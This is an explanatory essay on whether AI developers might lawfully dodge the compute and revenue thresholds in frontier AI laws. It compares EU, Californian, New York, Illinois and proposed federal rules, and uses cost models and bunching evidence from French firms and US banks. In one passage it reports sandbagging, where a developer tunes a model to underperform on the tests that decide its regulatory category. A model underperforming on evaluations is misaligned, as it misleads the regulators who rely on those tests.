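# Is regulatory arbitrage around frontier AI thresholds a serious practical risk?

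## What are the thresholds, and what counts as arbitrage around them?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. A developer could not tell from a phrase like "the most capable models" whether a law covers it, so lawmakers have set numerical thresholds. The main one is for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three states also set a threshold for company revenue, and apply their strictest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

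Any fixed threshold gives those near it a reason to stay on the side with fewer obligations. Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully arranging a model, a release or a company so that a rule does not apply, while keeping most of what the rule was meant to regulate. Some critics expect AI developers to do this. Others answer that a company competing at the frontier cannot keep its training runs below a compute threshold without falling behind, and that any arbitrage will come from smaller developers and from firms that build on other people's models.

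### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Developers count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. How fast the chips run, in operations per second, is a separate quantity. For an ordinary language model a simple approximation gives the total:

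training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the work per parameter per token: about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to pass the text forward through the model, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

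6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gave the same figure. The model therefore sits at nearly four times the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP, and at a little over a third of the American line of 10^26. A developer who wants a lower total has two dials to turn, a smaller model or less text. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active part goes into the sum.)

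Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and compute is a rough guide to that. As developers increase compute, data and parameters together, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, called a scaling law. Real-world abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

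Practical advantages probably mattered as much as the science in the choice of compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls compute the most suitable metric now available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. It also warns against using compute alone to decide what safety measures a model needs.

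Training compute becomes a less accurate proxy for ability as methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the compute would. At that pace, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two and a half years, so an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP in autumn 2023 would have needed about 10^25 by spring 2026. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can also add ability with comparatively little compute. So can letting a model work longer on each answer, and none of the legal counts include the compute used to answer customers.

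Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, goes further and finds no strong technical basis for the present definitions. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 as the threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. Compute can still be a good first filter even if nothing special happens to a model at 10^26.

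There is also no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the last big pre-training run, while the EU counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model close to a threshold could fall on either side of it, depending on the counting method.

### The lines in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers training models above it had to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, and the United States had no such threshold in force for most of 2025.

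The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and crossing it creates a presumption that the developer can contest. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model, meaning one whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using a longer list of criteria, or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption, but the Commission could still designate the model. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the systemic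 risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California's SB 53 has two thresholds, one for compute and one for revenue, as Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* explains. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later modifications as well as the original run, must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only those developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of their models.

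New York initially departed from the approach of the other laws but later returned to it. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models above 10^26 FLOP whose compute had cost more than $100 million. It also counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had distilled it from one and the compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains similar abilities with less compute. This clause was the most direct attempt in any of these laws to close a known way to stay under the threshold.

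The RAISE Act's original cost floor and distillation clause never bound anyone. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The amendment replaced both provisions with California's wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's chronology, says it was signed on 27 March 2026, nine months before the act takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new test for large developers as identical to California's $500 million test. The duties now resemble California's as well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside the definition.

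Illinois copied both numbers and also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out this requirement, which neither of the other states imposes. The framework and audit duties start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

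Congress may yet replace all three state regimes. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties. A successor bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It applies basic reporting duties to every developer above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue, and adds duties for two tiers of larger developers. A "large" developer, which has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months, must publish a framework and undergo yearly audits. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue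 and $10 billion in AI spending, and a licensed outside body must also judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

Both conditions must hold in each tier. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion but sold almost nothing would owe only the basic reports. Under the state laws, a developer without revenue also stays out of the strictest class. The federal regulator could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made dangerous abilities possible with smaller training runs. The European Commission can move its own threshold in either direction.

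The bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was sent to committee the day it was introduced. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November. The full text is still to come, so the federal figures may change.

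| Law | Compute line | Line for the stricter duties | Dates, and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | None | Biden issued it on 30 October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption that the developer can rebut | None | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
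| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Became law on 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | 10^26 FLOP and compute cost above $100 million, or distillation from such a model at a cost above $5 million | A single tier, for developers with more than $100 million of total compute spending on frontier models | Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025; the amendment displaced it before it took effect |
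| New York RAISE Act, amended text | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a further tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026; not law, and under revision |

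### Lines that companies draw for themselves

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These mainly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do rather than what went into training it. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model has this ability, the company commits to stronger safeguards.

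A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to apply. Nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will cross it, because the tests need a model to run on. The result also depends on which tests the company picks and how hard it tries to draw out the model's abilities. The company writes the threshold too, and can rewrite it. Someone who wanted to game it would choose loose wording or tests unlikely to reveal the model's abilities, without changing the training run.

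The American laws link compute and revenue thresholds to capability thresholds. Under SB 53, as Gluck shows, a large developer must define its own capability thresholds and explain how it checks its models against them, and the state does not prescribe what they should be. The compute and revenue thresholds determine which developers have this duty. A developer below them may still keep a framework voluntarily. The EU AI Act links compute and capability more closely. It defines systemic-risk models by how their capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of them.

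### What counts as arbitrage

A lot of conduct near a threshold looks like arbitrage but isn't. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and hides this from California has broken the law, and the remedy is better enforcement rather than a better threshold. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP because it ran out of money is under the threshold by coincidence. A company that withholds a model from Europe altogether has left that market, so it gives up the customers there as well as avoiding the duties.

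The definition requires a company to keep most of what the rule aims at, as well as to act lawfully. A company that trains a deliberately weaker model to avoid the paperwork doesn't meet the first requirement. The law has changed its behaviour, but the model lacks the dangerous ability that lawmakers had in mind, and they may be content with that outcome. Arbitrage requires either a model below the threshold with roughly the abilities of those above it, or a company that keeps building such models under a corporate form that the revenue test misses.

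Arbitrage is hard to distinguish from coincidence because the difference is whether the developer would have made the same choice without the rule, which outsiders can seldom observe. They can look for internal documents, design choices that make no engineering sense, or bunching, which is an unusual concentration of firms or products just on the lightly regulated side of a threshold. A single model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a 10^26 threshold, is very weak evidence of arbitrage.

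In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) give the most developed account of this kind of arbitrage, applying the adversarial methods of computer security to the EU AI Act. They use the term "avoision" for conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and make economic sense for the firm. They classify it by how much of the Act the firm is trying to escape.

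A firm can try to stay outside the scope of the EU AI Act entirely. It might run its AI outside the EU, have a person there read the output before making a decision that affects Europeans, and then argue that only the human decision reached the EU. A firm that accepts that the Act covers this kind of work might instead claim an exemption, for scientific research or for open-source release, without contributing the openness that the exemption is meant to reward. A firm that accepts regulation might still aim for a category with lighter duties. For instance, a supplier of AI for schools could present its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, because high-risk educational systems carry heavier duties.

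Gaming the compute threshold, or "FLOP-gaming", belongs in this last group. Yew and colleagues describe three forms: training a small model that performs like larger ones, distilling a model below the threshold from one above it, and spreading training over so many separate devices that the total compute is hard to add up. The exemptions matter less at the frontier because the Act's relief for open-source models doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

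Two of their entries fit the definition badly. The first is efficient small models. Every developer wants more ability for less compute, with or without a law, so such a model is not by itself evidence of avoidance. The second is sandbagging, where a developer tunes a model to underperform on the tests that decide its category. Yew and colleagues liken this to Volkswagen's illegal "defeat devices", which cut a car's emissions only during testing. Giving the Commission sandbagged scores would be evasion, because developers can be fined under the AI Act for supplying misleading information.

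The taxonomy lists possible forms of arbitrage, which makes it useful for deciding where to look. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 there was little documentation of such conduct around the Act, and that no court had yet interpreted the Act.

### Four tests

Four questions determine whether arbitrage around these thresholds is a serious practical risk, and a worrying answer to one does not settle the others.

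Arbitrage requires both a motive and the means. A developer has a motive only if the duties would cost it more than staying under the threshold, which may differ between a company at the frontier and one two years behind. It has the means only if it can legally build a highly capable model with less compute than the threshold, or legally structure itself so that it falls outside the revenue test.

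The EU's threshold has applied to developers since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, so any avoidance of those two has had some time to show. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027, so the absence of known avoidance under them is not yet evidence of anything.

A model that falls below a threshold may harm nobody. The state laws exist to prevent catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. Gaps in the thresholds are serious if they exempt models that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe on that scale, and if the duties those models were exempted from would have made it less likely.

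## What does a developer gain or lose by staying under a threshold?

A developer that keeps a model under a threshold avoids the duties that apply above it but gives up the benefits of the extra compute. People who worry about arbitrage and people who dismiss it mostly disagree about how large that gain and loss are.

### The racing argument

Those who dismiss the worry argue that a company competing for the lead will train the best model it can afford and accept the paperwork. They reason that more training compute has produced better models, that better models bring revenue and investment, and that compliance costs very little compared with a training run.

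The evidence supports the first premise fairly well. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues report that compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. They also report that developers have tended to use better algorithms to train larger models rather than to shrink their training runs.

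Outsiders can't see how much revenue a given amount of compute brings in, so the best evidence for the second premise is what companies are willing to pay. Companies may be wrong about what their models will earn, but they base their decisions on what they expect. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the current generation of training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that, such a cluster passes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and a company determined to stay under the American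 threshold would have to stop the run by then.

The most detailed figures for the third premise come from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a policy non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules at the time. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, which was tougher than the other versions under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation that the model fails once and has to repeat, and a system for documentation and quality control. The total is roughly €1.0 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million for one at 10^26, or 0.42% and 0.07% of the total investment in the model, respectively.

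Those percentages somewhat understate the relative cost of compliance, because the investment includes buying the chips and a year of salaries. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that compute for the final training run alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Compliance adds about 14% to that cost at the EU's threshold and 2% at the American one, treating a euro as a dollar.

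Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, also arrived at a small number in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, by asking several language models how many hours a developer would need to comply with an early, stricter version of the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, about one full-time employee, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The method is crude, and when AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* applied it to a California privacy rule, two of the models gave 400 to 580 hours where the official estimate was 120. The cost of the AI laws could easily be several times any published figure and still be small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. Some of that cost isn't extra, since SB 53 largely turns into law what the major companies already claim to do.

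### The case that a threshold changes behaviour

A developer whose largest model took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under SB 53, but a slightly longer training run would trigger every duty that applies to a company of its size. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry this "regulatory cliff" could lead companies to stay just below 10^26 FLOP, or to structure their operations to avoid crossing $500 million in revenue. Cohere, which develops language models and so has a stake in where the thresholds fall, similarly warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that developers might game the compute count without addressing the risks. Neither paper gives an example of a developer doing so.

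The policy writer Dean Ball explained why developers might stay under a compute threshold in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). US banking law regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold, but few banks will shrink to escape a rule because they want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that developers already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. On this view, even a rule that is inexpensive to follow could change a developer's decision if it was already close.

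Ball is right that every developer wants more ability per unit of compute, but that doesn't mean every developer wants to use less compute in total. A developer that learns to get the same ability from half the compute can spend less or train a better model for the same money, and the leading companies have mostly chosen to train better models. A company whose customers need only a certain level of ability has more reason to spend less. Ball thought efficiency mattered even more to small and medium-sized firms than to large ones.

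A developer may also be able to get under a threshold without changing its model, because there is no agreed way to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether work counts twice if it is lost in a crash and has to be repeated, and whether compute used on an experimental technique that added nothing counts at all. They expect states to answer these questions differently, and companies near the threshold to have an incentive to exploit the gaps. A developer that relies on a favourable reading of the counting rules gives up no capability, so the racing argument does not apply.

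Racing can even raise the cost of compliance. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, the act's sponsor argues that companies come under pressure to skip safety steps when competitors do so and get to market first. The published estimates cover staff time and outside evaluations but not delay, and a few weeks' delay could cost a leading developer far more than the staff. The American state laws require reports but don't make developers wait for permission. The risk of delay is greater in the EU, because the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

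### A worked comparison

A simple rule captures the choice. The developer should stay under the threshold if

C + p × F > V

where C is the cost of compliance, F is the fine for a breach, p is the chance of incurring it, and V is the profit that the developer would lose by selling a weaker model. A developer that stays lawfully under the threshold faces none of the fines attached to the duties above it, so p × F belongs with the costs of crossing.

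The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. For one with $100 million, 3% would be only $3 million, so the €15 million maximum applies. Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers these fines, had no lower cap for small and medium-sized firms when the Act was adopted in 2024. Such firms do get a lower cap on fines under Article 99, where the maximum is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. The Commission must still keep fines under Article 101 proportionate, so a small company would probably pay less than the maximum.

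The table applies the rule to the EU's threshold, assuming a 5% chance of the maximum fine and counting one euro as one dollar. A 5% chance is probably too high for a company that is trying to comply. The published compliance costs may be too low, so the table also shows the result with costs ten times higher.

| | Company with $50 billion in revenue | Company with $100 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
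| Compliance cost, from The Future Society's estimates | $1.4 million | $1.0 million |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Expected fine at a 5% chance | $75 million | $0.75 million |
| Total cost of crossing | $76 million (0.15% of revenue) | $1.75 million (1.75% of revenue) |
| Total if compliance costs ten times as much | $89 million (0.18% of revenue) | $10.75 million (10.75% of revenue) |

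The large company should cross the threshold if the weaker model would cost it more than $76 million to $89 million in profit. Assuming half of every lost dollar of sales would have been profit, that means losing 0.3% to 0.4% of its sales. A leading developer that held its models under 10^25 FLOP while rivals trained with ten or a hundred times as much would surely lose more. The choice is harder for the small company. On the same assumption about profit, it should stay under if the weaker model would cost it less than 3.5% of its sales, or less than 21.5% on the higher estimate of compliance costs.

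American penalties add little to what a developer gains by staying under a threshold. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue brings in about every ten minutes. Morrison Foerster gives the same cap for the amended RAISE Act, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists $3 million for repeat violations. The New York legislature had originally approved caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. The lower fines reduce developers' incentive both to comply with the act and to avoid being covered by it.

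The small company would gain little by staying under the American threshold. With revenue under $500 million, it would owe only the basic reports if it crossed. Lack of money will probably keep it under 10^26 FLOP regardless of the law, since the compute for a run that size would cost about 70% of its annual revenue, unless prices have fallen a long way since 2024 or investors pay. It could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold is the one that might change its plans.

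### When the lost capability is small

How much weaker a model is for staying under the threshold depends on how far over it the developer wanted to go, though the comparison so far has mostly assumed a large gap. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, as estimated, a developer that wanted ten times the threshold and stops just below it falls two and a half years behind, while one that wanted only 20% more than the threshold falls less than two and a half months behind.

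Suppose the small company planned a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Staying under the threshold would give up about two and a half months of progress, and the company earns about $20 million in that time. Even if the slightly weaker model reduced those sales by 5%, the company would lose $1 million in revenue and perhaps $500,000 in profit. Crossing would cost at least $1.75 million, so it should stay under. If it had planned a model of 10^26 FLOP, staying under would give up two and a half years of progress, and crossing would probably be the better choice if it could pay for the run.

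The large company has less to gain from staying under the threshold. If it planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, trimming the run would avoid the American duties but not the European ones, saving perhaps $1.5 million to $14 million. The company takes in about $10 billion in two and a half months, and losing even 0.3% of that would cancel the saving. It would also face the same choice again very soon, because at the growth rate that Erben and colleagues report, a developer that wants 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today will want about five times as much in a year. Once one of its models is over the threshold, it has to maintain a company-wide safety framework, so keeping the next model under avoids little beyond that model's own report.

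This leaves the large company with two plausible reasons to stay under the threshold. The model may be a secondary one whose buyers wouldn't notice the difference, or the counting rule may be vague enough for the company to get the whole model under without giving anything up.

### How well can a regulator check?

Developers don't need to conceal lawful arbitrage, but the chance of detection still matters. It limits how aggressively they can interpret the counting rules in their favor, and it affects whether they might cross the threshold without reporting it.

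The EU is better placed than California to track training compute. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the compute used in training, even below the threshold, and supply the figure on request, as Erben and colleagues explain. SB 53 places no requirements on a developer whose models are all under 10^26 FLOP, so California gets no equivalent figure. A provider near the EU's threshold also has to decide early whether to stay under it, because Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the Commission's guidelines, says that notification may be due before training ends.

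A regulator with the documents can compare two estimates. One starts from the model, using the parameters and training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, run for 30 days at 40% of that peak, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is over the EU's threshold. At 35%, the total is 9.1 × 10^24 and the model is under it. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by a factor of two for the same run, and they give a more than tenfold difference as an example of an implausible mismatch. The check therefore works well against a developer that hides most of a run, but badly against one that slightly understates a total near the threshold, which is where arbitrage would happen.

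Cloud companies could supply a better figure, since they log how much computing their customers use. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, some developers are closely tied to their cloud provider or part of the same company, and a determined customer could split a run between several providers. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters and investigating models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute. Employees can also disclose such runs.

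Hiding a model seems unlikely to be worth the risk for a large company. A 2024 Transformer article calls secretly training a frontier model "vanishingly unlikely", because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. On the table's figures, a large company that hid a model would save $1.4 million and risk a fine of $1.5 billion, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter it. If compliance costs ten times as much, a one-in-a-hundred chance is enough. A small company would save $1 million and risk $15 million, so deterring it takes about a 7% chance of the maximum fine, or 67% if compliance costs ten times as much. Because the fine might be below the maximum, the chance of being fined would have to be higher still. The fines are therefore weakest as a deterrent for small companies,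 which have the most reason to avoid the threshold.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mätzler writes that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Refusing to answer is itself an offence. The office has also opened a channel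 for whistleblowers, which may prove more useful than compute figures because an employee may know why a training run stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

### Why a revenue threshold works differently

Ball argues that a compute threshold pushes developers the way they already lean. A revenue threshold does the opposite, because companies want revenue and few would turn away sales to escape some reporting duties. If the threshold is $500 million a year, a company that expects $505 million would have to give up $5 million in sales, and with it perhaps $2.5 million in profit, to save around $1.4 million in compliance costs. Staying under would leave a company better off only if it expected to exceed the threshold by less than about $3 million, or $28 million if compliance costs ten times as much.

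Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the best-known case for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that funds start-ups and wants them exempt. They argue that a company with high revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors, while a company with a large training run may be a start-up that has spent its investors' money and sold very little. They also think that thresholds based on training cost can't work when several companies contribute to one model. Their example is a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training step probably cost under $1,000, but that the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all of the two companies' related research.

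The point about attribution is good, and it applies to compute too. But Appenzeller and Perault's case for revenue is mainly about who can afford the duties, and a start-up with no sales can still train a dangerous model. Which companies a revenue threshold exempts also depends heavily on where it is set. They mention a Texas proposal for a $100 billion threshold, which they say would probably still separate start-ups from larger providers, but it would exempt the $50 billion company in the table.

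A company could stay under a revenue threshold without selling less by booking sales in a separate company, or by putting the laboratory in one firm and the product in another. SB 53 addresses the simplest version of this by including affiliates' revenue in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on research spending, such as $1 billion a year, and consider the objection that companies could split up to avoid that too. They answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

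SB 53's revenue test also has a gap that developers can benefit from without planning to. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer whose revenue grows from $100 million in one year to $2 billion in the next therefore stays outside the stricter class for the whole second year.

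## What have companies done at fixed thresholds in other fields?

AI thresholds are new, but companies in other industries have faced fixed legal thresholds for decades. Economists have a standard way of checking whether companies avoid them.

### How bunching reveals avoidance

The method measures bunching just below a threshold. Economists first estimate how many firms there would be at each size without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to firms well away from the threshold and extending it across. They then subtract that estimate from the actual number. If the curve predicts 300 firms with 49 employees and there are actually 400, the excess is 100. There should also be a gap just above the threshold, where those firms would otherwise have been.

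*Bunching*, Kleven's (2016) review of this research, distinguishes kinks, where the cost of growing starts to rise faster, from notches, where the cost jumps. The AI thresholds are notches, because a single operation over the limit triggers all the duties at once. No firm should choose a size slightly above a notch, since it would do better by stopping at the line, and this leaves a gap in the range of firm sizes. The gap ends at the size where a firm would do equally well by stopping or crossing, so researchers can infer what the rule costs from the gap's width, without surveying firms.

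A pile-up at a threshold can also have an innocent cause, such as a preference for round numbers. Careful studies therefore check whether the pile-up existed before the rule and whether similar ones appear at round numbers with no legal meaning.

### French firms at 50 employees

When French employers reach 50 workers, they must, among other things, share profits with staff, form a health and safety committee, and set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, looked for the effect of these duties in the tax returns of French manufacturers.

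Away from the 50-employee threshold, the number of firms fell about 3.5-fold with each doubling of headcount. Near it, there were more firms with 46 to 49 employees than this pattern would imply, and fewer with 50 to 58. Firms just below the threshold were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, while only 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52 kept the same headcount.

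Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost a firm the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on wages, minus a fixed saving that they tentatively attribute to better record-keeping. For a firm hiring its fiftieth worker, the net cost is about a fifth of one average salary, or 0.4% of payroll. In their model, only some firms stay at 49 workers to avoid this cost. Firms with better managers give up more profit by staying small, so the best-managed firms grow past 49 and pay it.

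Much of this pile-up may come from firms under-reporting their workforce. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recounted each firm's workers from payroll records, which employers can't easily falsify, using the same definition as the tax form. In the recount, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers were much more likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two.

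Firms risk little by declaring a wrong headcount on the tax form, and the declared figure is often the only one that unions and employees can see. The law bases the duty to have a works council on a different count, but in practice whether a firm has one seems to depend on the declared number. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it explained much, partly because firms just below the line also invest more per worker. That is weak evidence, because a firm that understates its headcount will appear to invest more per worker even if its investment hasn't changed. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, but these rest mainly on the lower number of firms at every size above the line, not on the spike. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent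 Regulation Thresholds*, the working paper behind the recount, suggests that the threshold has only limited effects on growth. Some firms probably do stay small, but the spike looks mostly like evasion through false reporting rather than arbitrage.

### American banks at $10 billion and above

Most banks won't shrink to escape a rule, as Dean Ball points out, but those close to a threshold have limited their growth.

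The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, put heavier duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These banks answer to an additional regulator, run annual stress tests, and can charge shops only about half the previous average fee for a debit-card payment. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, examined banks with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion. In the five years or so before the act, 48% of quarterly observations of these banks were under $10 billion, compared with 77% afterwards. The ranges from $7 billion to $9 billion and from $11 billion to $13 billion showed no such shift. The rate at which banks just under $10 billion crossed that threshold and stayed above it for a year also fell, from 15% to 7%. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) likewise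 found that banks just below one of the act's thresholds expanded their assets and lending more slowly.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, a bank that stops at the threshold loses this share of its profit:

share lost = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d), where d = ln(preferred size ÷ threshold)

A bank that would prefer to have $11 billion in assets gives up only 0.4% of its profit by stopping at $10 billion, because the last loans a bank makes earn little more than they cost. The loss rises to 1.5% for a bank that would prefer $12 billion and 15% for one that would prefer $20 billion.

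The pile-up implied that crossing $10 billion cost a bank 0.41% of annual profit, and that crossing the act's next threshold, at $50 billion, cost another 0.11%. So only banks with a preferred size between $10 billion and about $11 billion, or between $50 billion and about $52 billion, had a reason to stay below a threshold. Estimates from banks' self-reports had been much higher, at 1.8% of profit in one survey and 9.9% in another. AI developers' own statements about compliance costs probably deserve a similar discount.

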